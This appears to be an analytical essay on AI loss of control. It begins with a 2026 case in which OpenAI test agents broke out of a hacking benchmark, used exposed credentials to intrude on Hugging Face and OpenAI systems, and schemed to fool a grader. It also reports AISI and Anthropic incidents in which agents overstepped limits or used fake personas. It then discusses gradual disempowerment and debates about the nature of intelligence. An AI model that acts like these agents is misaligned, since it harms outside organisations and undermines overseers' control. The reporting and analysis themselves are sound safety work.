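The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, the agent is told about a weakness in a practice program and has to use it to retrieve hidden data, called the flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. It ran the models without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its public products, to measure the most they could do. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model that it never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with its safeguards on.

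The first signs had appeared in training two months earlier. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file left a note in a shared software store, asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own. On 27 June, after an alert, security staff found agents using the store as a message board during an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic made the store unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the routes it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

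| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the public internet and set up a new message board |
| 10 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online |
| 11–13 | Agents take over parts of Hugging Face's live systems and copy private data and code |
| 13 | Hugging Face shuts the agents out |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
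| 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to agents intruding on its own research systems |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and blocks the test |

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face shut the agents out. Early on 12 July, a large share of them, including all the main coordinators, had stopped running at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an outside process ended them.

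### What the agents were after

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without hacking the practice programs. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the named weakness, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

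OpenAI describes the motive differently, as cheating by finding the solutions online, but on both accounts the agents broke into a company to pass a test. METR's figures are consistent with both motives. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. An AI system made these classifications, and the investigators had no time to check them carefully.

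They were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check the transcripts, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had already calculated.

The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulative, although it probably took part in the hacking. These objections rarely changed what the agents did. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

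### Incidents in other tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026) reports that the three incidents occurred across six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the outside testing environments were misconfigured. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, the earliest incident dated from April, three months before Anthropic found it.

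The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Nine of these runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol. These proportions are a poor guide to how often such behaviour occurs, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort and later agents reused accounts it had left behind.

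That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. Its staff ended the runs within an hour of an alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began.

A model that thinks it is in a simulation may attack a company without intending to harm anyone real. This limits what Anthropic's cases show about intentions, though *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the three models involved behaved differently from one another once there was evidence that the targets were real. AISI can't yet say when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The Hugging Face case is stronger evidence of intentions, because agents there wrote that the company's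 systems were off limits and carried on.

### What kind of intelligence the agents needed

The agents were far from superintelligent and had not gone through an intelligence explosion, but they were skilled at hacking and there were many of them. METR thinks that together they achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a long time. This supports the argument that many copies of an AI can be dangerous even if none of them is cleverer than a person.

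Explaining the case also doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. The agents found previously unknown flaws, yet spent days trying to get round a check that didn't exist. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect this mixture of insight and error from AI. Here the errors made the agents more harmful, because if they had understood the scorer correctly, they would have lost their main reason for attacking Hugging Face.

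It is harder to say whether the agents needed general intelligence. Besides hacking, they divided up work, settled disputes and talked one another into risky experiments. Both models were general-purpose, so the case can't show that a program with only hacking skills would have done the same.

The behaviour of OpenAI's agents bears on Müller and Cannon's question about AlphaGo+++, an imagined Go program that could think of robbing a bank but not of reasons against it. The agents could think of both unauthorised actions and reasons against them, and mostly went ahead. A system that can think broadly enough to threaten outsiders can evidently also raise ethical objections and not act on them. Müller and Cannon could reply that the agents questioned their methods but not whether passing the test was worthwhile, and that a more capable system might question that too. Written reasoning is also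 an imperfect record of what causes a model's behaviour.

The unauthorised actions did not require a single overriding goal either. Each agent had its own task, but many worked on problems that would help only others. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, usually after deciding that they had little chance of passing anyway. This is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive, but it fits Gallow's conclusion that an agent may have reason to want more options without any general bias towards survival.

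The agents gathered means useful for many goals, as instrumental convergence predicts. In METR's sample of 100, 66 showed a broader interest in acquiring credentials or shared computing resources. Nobody had designed the situation to elicit this behaviour, as researchers had in the laboratory experiments on shutdown. Although the tasks were limited, an agent that can't finish its task and doesn't give up has a reason to keep acquiring means until its time runs out.

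The case does not support the idea that only a conscious machine could be dangerous. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the message board, but the effect on Hugging Face did not depend on whether the agent felt excitement. The agents also didn't need bodies, but they did depend on OpenAI's computers, so staff could stop them by ending the runs.

### Whether people lost control

Whether this case counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, and this case falls well short of that. OpenAI's staff began stopping the runs less than six hours after the alert of 19 July, and they succeeded. Cleaning up took longer. OpenAI had to rebuild part of its research systems, and on 29 July it found and shut down another version of the research model that it had missed.

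The European Union's broader definition fits better. OpenAI could have shut the agents down at any time, but it had lost the ability to direct them reliably, since they were ignoring the test's rules and the limits of its environment. This lasted from 8 July, when the agents got back onto the internet, until 20 July. If the earlier message boards count, it began in May.

Hugging Face instead lost control, for about two days, over who could read or change parts of its own systems. It regained control by shutting the intruders out, as it might have done with human hackers, without knowing that they were AI agents that another company was testing.

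### Predicted failure or human error

OpenAI accepts much of the first reading. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security had. The technical report's explanation is that some agents had earned rewards in training by getting into parts of their environment that were meant to be closed to them, and that this kind of probing became more common as training went on. Nobody told the models to break into anything outside the test. Those who warn about misalignment had predicted that training could accidentally instil such habits.

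The other reading is that the failure was mainly human. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the signals that OpenAI missed or did not act on. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. People had set impossible tasks, trained a model not to give up, removed its safeguards and restarted the tests after an earlier intrusion. AISI also concedes that its choices partly enabled its agents' actions. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

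OpenAI's follow-up also supports this reading. OpenAI reports that the models' tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. It also says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Both claims come from preliminary or retrospective work, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe. But clear instructions also stopped most of the resistance in the shutdown experiments.

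There is also dispute about how well the targets were defended. Careless users had left credentials in public, and the agents might have failed without them. But OpenAI describes the systems its agents attacked as "hardened", and the agents also found new flaws. In AISI's worst case, one alert volunteer was enough to stop the malicious code. This is encouraging, but AISI notes that the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance.

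Pinsent Masons also reports that some commentators suspect the incidents were a publicity stunt to show off powerful products. This is hard to reconcile with how the incidents became public. Hugging Face, the victim, announced the attack five days before OpenAI admitted its part, and a government body reported the AISI incident.

These agents did harm while trying to do something else. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Sceptics can point to the agents' lack of hostility, but the arguments about planning never depended on agents being hostile.

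The two readings mostly answer different questions. Human error explains why the agents had the opportunity, but not why they used it. A model that reported that its task was impossible and stopped would have done no damage in the same badly guarded environment. All three conditions in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (capability, propensity and opportunity) were present on a small scale, and people could have prevented the incident by removing any one of them. The two readings disagree mainly about whether better containment and clearer instructions will still be enough when models are more capable.

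### From a contained incident to a permanent loss of control

A permanent loss of control would require much that did not happen here. Systems would have to keep running while people searched for them, obtain their own computers and money, and continue to defeat defenders who had learned from each attempt. OpenAI's account describes no agent copying its own model to outside machines or resisting when staff ended the tests. The agents seem to have had no goals beyond the scorer.

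This offers only limited reassurance. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's own systems obtained hundreds of stored secrets, including some belonging to its security monitoring tool, before anyone stopped them. One group also left behind notes and stolen keys that let agents based on a different model regain access days later, so unauthorised activity can continue after the runs that started it have ended.

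The known incidents are also a biased sample. OpenAI and AISI caught theirs because the agents set off alarms, and quieter behaviour might have gone unnoticed. But companies also run a huge number of tests, and only the worst cases make the news. At the rate Anthropic found, a million runs would include about 43 with unauthorised access, but that rate comes from tests of hacking in faulty environments and can't be applied to ordinary office work.

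The investigators could not determine how far the agents would have gone. They relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The limited set of questions they had agreed with OpenAI also left out whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. Testing the research model in other situations would be one way to find out, but METR had no access to it. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

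## The argument that humans lose control gradually

In 2026, OpenAI's staff could stop their agents by ending the runs. When people lose control gradually, it may be less obvious what to stop, because each AI system may be doing what its owner asks. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described such a future in his 2019 essay "What failure looks like". He expected machine learning to make people better at getting whatever they can measure, which is not always what they want. For example, a city that used AI to reduce reported crime might end up with fewer reports and as much crime as before. Christiano thought this could lead to a slow catastrophe. He also warned that training might produce systems that try to expand their own influence, and that these systems could cause sudden breakdowns.

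*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) cites Christiano and offers a more detailed argument, which doesn't require any AI system to seek influence. It argues that people could gradually lose their own influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government.

### The argument in six steps

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly produce outcomes that people want, but nothing guarantees this.
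2. People keep these systems serving them in two ways. They act deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence without trying, because the systems depend on human labour and thought.
3. If AI takes over that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
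5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can worsen drift in the others.
6. So people would probably become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

The argument relies most on the second step. Kulveit and colleagues say that people easily overlook the influence they get from being needed, because nobody has ever seen a society in which people lacked it.

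In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and for over a century about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to pay for labour. Most people have money to spend because someone needs their work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. AI might become better than people at almost any cognitive task. Firms that insisted on close human oversight would then lose business to firms that didn't. Workers would also have less reason to train for jobs that machines might soon do, which would speed up the change.

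People could lose influence even while getting richer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an economy has a total income of 100, of which workers receive 60. AI makes the economy ten times larger, and labour's share falls to 10 per cent. Workers now receive 100, but their wages buy only a tenth of what the economy produces, so businesses have less reason to cater to them. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If labour's share falls to 3 per cent, workers receive only 30, and they may also have to outbid AI companies for land and energy. That could lead to absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. Early signs could be misleading, because in the researchers' simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

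Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. That limit would weaken if AI systems could create and spread ideas without people. An early example of a cultural pattern that lasts partly because machines reproduce it easily is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Sydney did little harm, but users and journalists wrote about it, and their writing became training data for later models. Meta's Llama 3.1 would fall into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting.

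Governments need people to pay taxes and work as officials, soldiers and police, and police can refuse to fire on a crowd. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a government that lived on taxes from AI companies. If it also had automated surveillance and security forces, it would have less to fear from protests.

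The researchers argue that if governments replaced lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, people would depend for money on a government that no longer needed them. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process, though they believe people can still intervene.

### What control requires

Kulveit and colleagues explain why many institutions might drift in the same direction. Chin and colleagues examine how any person or institution loses control. By control they mean setting goals and reliably achieving them. The goals must be attainable, and anything that would happen anyway doesn't count, so nobody controls the sunrise. Drawing on cybernetics, the study of control and communication, they list four requirements:

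- *Goal-setting.* Whoever is in control must be able to set goals, and to change them when they fail or circumstances change.
- *A control loop.* Someone or something must sense what is happening, decide what to do and act, then sense the effects and start again.
- *Requisite variety.* There must be enough capacity to deal with the disturbances that arise.
- *Goal alignment.* The parts of an organisation must not work against each other or against the organisation's own goals.

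A benefits office might let AI decide who receives payments. If Parliament then told the office to stop concentrating on fraud and start paying people faster, the office could no longer easily change its goals, because it would have spent a lot of money on software built to catch fraud and would need years to replace it.

Its control loop may fail as well. If the same software sorts the complaints and wrongly marks most of them as resolved, managers will see few open complaints and conclude that all is well. They can still decide and act, but they will do so on false information.

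The office then dismisses half its staff because the software makes them seem unnecessary. Applicants start using AI to write appeals, and ten thousand arrive in a week. AI has increased the number of disturbances just as the office has reduced its capacity to handle them. Chin and colleagues describe a similar problem in courts and research journals, where fake evidence and poor papers now take far less effort to produce than to check.

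A real example of misaligned goals comes from the Netherlands, where authorities used AI from 2013 to 2019 to flag benefit applicants as high-risk, and officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Chin and colleagues presume that the system was picking out features related to nationality and income rather than finding fraud.

The office could fail in all four ways without any machine gaining control of benefits policy. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI "far below the level of superintelligence" can cause people to lose some control, and that such losses were possible long before today's systems. They add that it matters who has lost control, and of what. For example, a minister might still control the benefits budget even when an applicant can no longer be sure of paying her rent.

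A country can usually repair one failing government office because courts, journalists and voters can force changes. According to the gradual argument, loss of control would be worse because the institutions that should correct the failure would also be losing their dependence on people.

### Gradual disempowerment beside takeover

*AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three ways a takeover could disempower people. These three ways also help show what a takeover and a gradual loss of control have in common.

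| Form | What people lose | In a takeover | In gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domination | Freedom from illegitimate power over them | AI systems coerce people | A government might use AI to coerce people, but this isn't essential |
| Incapacitation | The ability to build a good life | AI systems seize resources | Wages collapse and necessities become too expensive |
| Disenfranchisement | Influence over the course of civilisation | AI systems seize the power to decide | People hand over decisions a few at a time |

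Bales focuses on takeover and sets aside gradual loss of control. He considers the most radical forms of disempowerment more plausible if AI systems have goals that cover large scales and long periods. But he notes that many systems with modest goals might together incapacitate or disenfranchise people, even if none of the systems aims to.

The two arguments treat human labour differently. Bales thinks AI systems would have most reason to control people if the systems could overpower them but still gained from their work or feared their interference. Even then, trading with people might take fewer resources and be safer than using force. On the gradual argument, people are in most danger when nobody needs their work, and trade won't protect people who have nothing to sell. So a critic can't answer both arguments by saying that advanced AI would have little use for human labour.

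### Whether replacing people takes general intelligence

The six steps don't mention intelligence, and most definitions of it don't affect them. An employer choosing between a person and a program compares the cost and quality of their work. This doesn't require a single scale of intelligence or evidence that the program feels anything, and the program doesn't have to be hostile. The objection that "intelligence is not power" is weak here, because people would hand over the power themselves.

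*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, and lists the AI's level of competence as "variable". People who reject talk of superintelligence can still accept part of the worry. A columnist for the technology news site ITWeb, for example, rejects such talk on the grounds that nobody has adequately settled what intelligence means, but thinks an unreliable AI system could do major harm if people gave it access and authority without enough oversight.

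The strong form of the argument, in which people lose nearly all their influence, assumes much more. AI would have to replace people across most work, but this wouldn't require general intelligence, because a thousand programs that each did one job would displace as many workers as one program that did them all. The programs also wouldn't have to reflect on their goals, as a general intelligence could. Reflection might not protect people's influence anyway, since a company could replace a program that objected to taking someone's job with one that didn't.

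Separate skills may still not be enough, because new kinds of work appear. When machines took over weaving, people moved to jobs that no machine could do. If each AI program can do only the job its developers built it for, people can keep moving as long as they learn new work faster than developers can automate it. The strong form therefore requires either AI that can learn new jobs as they appear or an industry that can quickly build a program for each one. Both require something close to general competence, though the AI industry as a whole could have it rather than any single program.

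Replacing most human work would also require machines that can do manual jobs, such as repairing a roof. Until robots improve a great deal, employers will need people for much physical work, even if office jobs disappear.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view that machine intelligence will be uneven is a better objection to this argument than to most other arguments for loss of control. If AI remains poor at some essential tasks, the people who do them will keep their bargaining power and may gain more, but they could be a small group. An oil state needs engineers, but this gives most of its other citizens little influence over the government. Lasting gaps in AI's abilities would therefore protect most people only if the work left to humans required a large share of the population.

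### Owners and voters

A critic can point out that people would still own the companies and elect the governments. Shareholders could tell AI-run firms what to do, and voters could tax or regulate those firms.

Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital doesn't preserve power during rapid technological change. The example is England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. This supports relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment, since many aristocratic families stayed rich. The aristocracy also lost power to other people. If a few thousand shareholders kept control of the AI economy, humanity as a whole would not have lost control, even though most people would have.

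The researchers accept that power might become concentrated in this way, but they think much of it could pass to AI systems instead, which would work too fast and on too large a scale for their owners to supervise closely. Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which is an early sign of this difficulty.

Proponents of this argument expect elections to continue but matter less. Politicians might rely on AI to recommend and draft laws and to explain existing ones. A government that didn't need its citizens' work or taxes would also lose less by restricting their rights.

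Pensioners and Norway both suggest that established institutions can protect people after the economic need for them has fallen. Most pensioners no longer work, yet governments in many democracies compete for their votes. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But pensioners have working relatives, and today's workers expect to become pensioners. Norway also still needs its workers and taxes them. No democracy has yet existed in conditions where almost nobody's labour mattered, so these examples make the strong conclusion less certain without refuting it.

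### Resistance and adaptation

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios describe a society sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as political movements against AI. Borrowing an image from Alex Roland's *War and Technology*, he compares technology to a door that inventors open and people choose whether to walk through.

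Jedlička also argues that people respond to what they believe is coming. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, the expectation of very advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives. He calls such a disruption a social singularity. It might lead to strict limits on AI, or to some other outcome that nobody can predict by extending present trends.

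This is a strong objection to any forecast of a smooth and inevitable decline. It is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask why people wouldn't notice and resist. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that a country that gave up the benefits of AI could fall behind its rivals. Their proposed remedies include compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AI systems can own. They expect such limits to work mostly as stopgaps, and only if many countries adopt them.

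Past resistance may also be a poor guide to future resistance. Workers won shorter hours and higher pay partly by going on strike, which works because employers need them. If AI removes that need, strikes will put little pressure on employers. Resistance would then be most likely to succeed early, while people still have leverage, but the harm may not yet seem serious enough for them to act.

### Whether ordinary dependence counts

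A critic might say that the loss of control Chin and colleagues describe isn't special to AI. If control means reliably achieving goals, people lose some of it whenever a train is late. They also depend on farmers, doctors and power companies that they couldn't replace.

They accept much of this. In their account, nobody ever has complete control, and losing control at one level need not matter at another. The *Titanic*, for example, could have stayed afloat with four of its watertight compartments flooded, but not with five. Dependence can even increase control. Few people can light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but anyone who can buy matches can light one more reliably than people who had to use sticks.

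The definition helps identify what has gone wrong in an organisation, but it doesn't show that anything terrible will follow. The researchers also let whoever sets a goal decide what counts as reliable. For the gradual argument to reach its conclusion, the losses would also have to be widespread and very hard to reverse. That is close to the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, except that in the gradual case each system might still obey its owner.

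Dependence on AI becomes harder to reverse when people lose the skills they would need to manage without it. Chin and colleagues cite trials in which people solved fraction problems with an AI assistant that the experimenters then withdrew without warning. They went on to solve 57 per cent of the test problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had the assistant. Another study linked endoscopists' regular use of AI to a fall in how often they detected adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. These are small losses of particular skills, and practice might restore them. An organisation that had dismissed everyone with the skill would take longer to recover.

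### How much people have delegated

People already let AI make or shape many decisions, including who gets a loan, which posts a social media site removes and which route a driver takes. Albania has appointed a chatbot called Diella as a minister, though Chin and colleagues say it has taken over decisions "at least on paper", which doesn't establish how much it really decides. A title is weak evidence of delegation. Even if an official signs every letter, a benefits office that always accepts its software's advice has delegated more than a government that gives AI only a title.

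Businesses also rely on a few AI suppliers. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of companies' use of language models through programming interfaces. A fault at one supplier could therefore affect many companies simultaneously, whereas human employees seldom all make the same mistake at once.

Some organisations have reversed decisions to rely more on AI. The payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, and it reduced its workforce. It later admitted that it had gone too far and resumed hiring people. Some police authorities stopped using live facial recognition because of its errors. This is the corrective feedback that Jedlička says gradual scenarios leave out. But these organisations reversed their decisions because the AI performed badly, whereas the gradual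 argument is about AI that performs well. If Klarna's assistants had served customers better and more cheaply than people could, the company would have had no commercial reason to rehire anyone.

None of these cases shows how far people's overall influence has fallen. The long-run figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite for labour's share of American GDP show no collapse, but they predate the wide use of AI agents. The researchers suggest more direct measures, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes and the amount of money it spends without supervision. A steady rise in both at successful companies would be better evidence for their argument than another example of a badly run benefits office.

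## Whether people's fears follow their view of intelligence

An argument may not need an assumption that most of its supporters hold. For example, none of the six steps in the argument about gradual loss of control mentions a single scale of intelligence, but someone might accept the argument because they think machines are moving up such a scale and will soon pass people. Someone who gave up that belief might then reject the argument, but it would be as strong as before. The substitution test shows only what an argument logically requires, so finding out what its supporters believe takes evidence about them.

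### Realists and pluralists

Oldenburg and colleagues think that AI researchers draw opposite conclusions from the same results because they hold different, usually unstated, views of intelligence. Intelligence realists believe in one universal capacity that science can discover and use to rank all intelligent systems. Pluralists believe in many capacities, each of which makes sense only in the setting where it developed. The desert ant, for example, finds its way home by keeping track of distance and direction. This works well on featureless ground but would work very badly in a forest, so a pluralist sees no point in asking whether the ant is a better navigator than an animal that uses landmarks.

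On this account, realists mainly fear a superintelligence and look for general methods of controlling it. Pluralists see separate dangers, such as biased decisions in criminal justice, lost jobs and misinformation, and want a safeguard for each. The thesis is about which dangers people take seriously, and a pluralist may be just as worried as a realist.

Because researchers seldom say what they think intelligence is, Oldenburg and colleagues provide a table of signs from which a reader can infer it. Six of its eight rows are, in simplified form:

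| What to look at | Sign of realism | Sign of pluralism |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Combined across subjects | Kept separate |
| Comparisons | "X is more intelligent than Y" | No ranking of different kinds of system |
| Steady gains from larger models | Progress towards general intelligence | Better results on particular tests |
| Failures | More data or engineering will fix them | Machine and human thought differ in kind |
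| Preferred design | One general-purpose model | Specialised models |
| Main risk | Artificial general intelligence | Present harms in particular settings |

The table also has a column for mixed positions, and Oldenburg and colleagues describe the two views as ends of a continuum.

In 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues read GPT-4's competence in many fields as an early, incomplete form of general intelligence, and its poor long-term planning as a missing component that further training might supply. Mitchell had warned in 2021 against mistaking success at a narrow task for a first step towards general intelligence. She cited the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon. AI planning has since improved a great deal, as the hacking tests show. Bubeck and colleagues were right to expect engineering to help,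 but a pluralist can accept this and still deny that a single capacity explains the improvement.

The last row of the table lists fear of superintelligence as a sign of realism, which makes it circular to use the whole table to show that realists fear superintelligence. A fair test would classify researchers by the other rows and then ask what they fear. Oldenburg and colleagues instead support their thesis by interpreting published work. They did not survey researchers or count how many fit the pattern.

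Their account of regulation is also too simple. They expect pluralists to favour rules for particular uses of AI, and cite the European Union's AI Act as an example because it sorts risks by use. But the Act also has rules for general-purpose models, and the accompanying code of practice includes the broad definition of loss of control.

### Intelligence and the right to rule

People might also fear intelligent machines because of what they have learned to associate with intelligence. In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020) finds that people have often used the concept to justify power. Plato wanted philosophers to rule. Aristotle went further and argued that nature intended some people to rule and others to obey, depending on how much reason they had. He ranked men above women and masters above slaves on this basis.

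In Christian Europe, piety mattered more than mental ability, and kings claimed a divine or inherited right to their thrones. From the seventeenth century, Aristotle's argument suited both republicans, who wanted talent to replace birth as the qualification for power, and colonial governments, which wanted a justification for conquest.

People then tried to measure intelligence. Francis Galton, who later coined the word "eugenics", tried to show in 1869 that people inherit mental ability and that it determines their success. In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet designed a test to identify children who needed special education, but American psychologists who were active in the eugenics movement turned it into a way of ranking everyone. During the First World War they tested 1.75 million army recruits. One of them, Carl Brigham, used the results in 1923 to rank races by intelligence,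 but later admitted that his analysis was baseless.

Cave thinks this history makes the fear of superintelligence easier to understand, because anyone who has absorbed the idea that the more intelligent are natural masters will expect more intelligent machines to become masters too. The same idea may also explain why, as the researcher Kate Crawford observed, the loudest voices on the subject belonged to affluent white men. It has long served to justify their position, so they have the most to lose if something more intelligent appears. People who already live under the rule of supposedly superior beings might be less alarmed by another.

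This could help explain the appeal of Russell's comparison with gorillas. A reader who thinks of intelligence as a qualification for ruling may accept without question that it explains people's power over gorillas. However, Cave offers no data on whether people who think this way are more afraid of AI. A survey could test his account, which implies, for example, that affluent white men worry about superintelligence more than other people do.

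Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for hidden assumptions in academic papers on AI and existential risk. They found 233 papers in two scholarly databases and analysed the 81 that remained after they removed duplicates and papers that did not meet their criteria. Many of the papers present machines and people as competitors. A considerable proportion link loss of control to consciousness, self-awareness or other mental states. One defines an intelligent machine as a sentient one, and another predicts that AI will develop motives once it becomes aware that it can die. Some published fears therefore depend on the assumption that AI will have a humanlike mind, although the main arguments for loss of control don't.

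Bareis and colleagues reviewed only papers about existential risk, so their review can't show whether researchers who ignore the subject think differently about minds. They also left out books and online essays, and so missed much of the debate, including Bostrom's 2014 book.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay published on 7 October 2026, the science writer Philip Ball argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of "super-smart men" whose creations are beyond most people's comprehension. The machines then seem dangerous because their makers are thought to be geniuses. Ball was responding to the alarm that followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, supported Coxon and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than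 10 per cent. Ball objects less to this number than to the assumption that the people who build AI must know best. His account resembles Cave's, except that the belief in superior intelligence begins with the makers and extends to their products.

### What the origin of a fear can show

The obvious reply to Cave and Ball is that a belief can have a disreputable origin and still be true, so refuting Carlsmith's argument still requires showing that one of its six premises is false or unlikely. Cave himself says that the misuse of intelligence testing does not discredit the whole field, and he doesn't propose abandoning the word "intelligence".

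A belief's origins matter more when little else supports it. If people accept that the more intelligent will rule only because it feels obvious, they have reason to trust that feeling less once they learn that the belief helped justify slavery and conquest. Similarly, people who can't check the reasoning behind Hubinger's estimate have only his word as an expert, so it is fair for Ball to ask why the public should trust him.

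But the industry's influence can't be the whole explanation. Turing, Wiener and Good raised the worry decades before any AI company could profit from it, and Ball acknowledges such warnings are not new. People's interests could also explain the opposite view. An engineer whose salary depends on selling AI has a motive to believe it is safe, but that doesn't make AI dangerous.

### What surveys and interviews have found

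The most direct survey is by Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at a major machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Their answers tended to fall into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control, and others saw it as an agent that they can't. The survey's results for four of the statements show where the professional groups differed:

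| Statement | Agreement, all respondents | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

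Field concludes that some of the disagreement comes from different conceptions of AI itself. His figures suggest that safety researchers disagree with their colleagues less about what goals AI will have than about whether people could stop it. The three groups gave similar answers about self-preservation, but safety researchers were far more doubtful that people could switch AI off. This comparison is weak because the survey included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

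Field also found that many experts did not know the main arguments. Only 21 per cent knew the term "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well, and those who did were slightly less likely to call the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). He suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but it is at least as plausible that people who are already worried read more about safety. When Field gave respondents short texts about AI, three of which were warnings, their opinions hardly changed.

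Seeing AI as a tool or as an agent is different from having a view of intelligence. Field defined artificial general intelligence for all respondents as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Realists and pluralists could both use this definition. One respondent did raise the issue, writing that intelligence and autonomy are orthogonal and that current language models have no objectives of their own.

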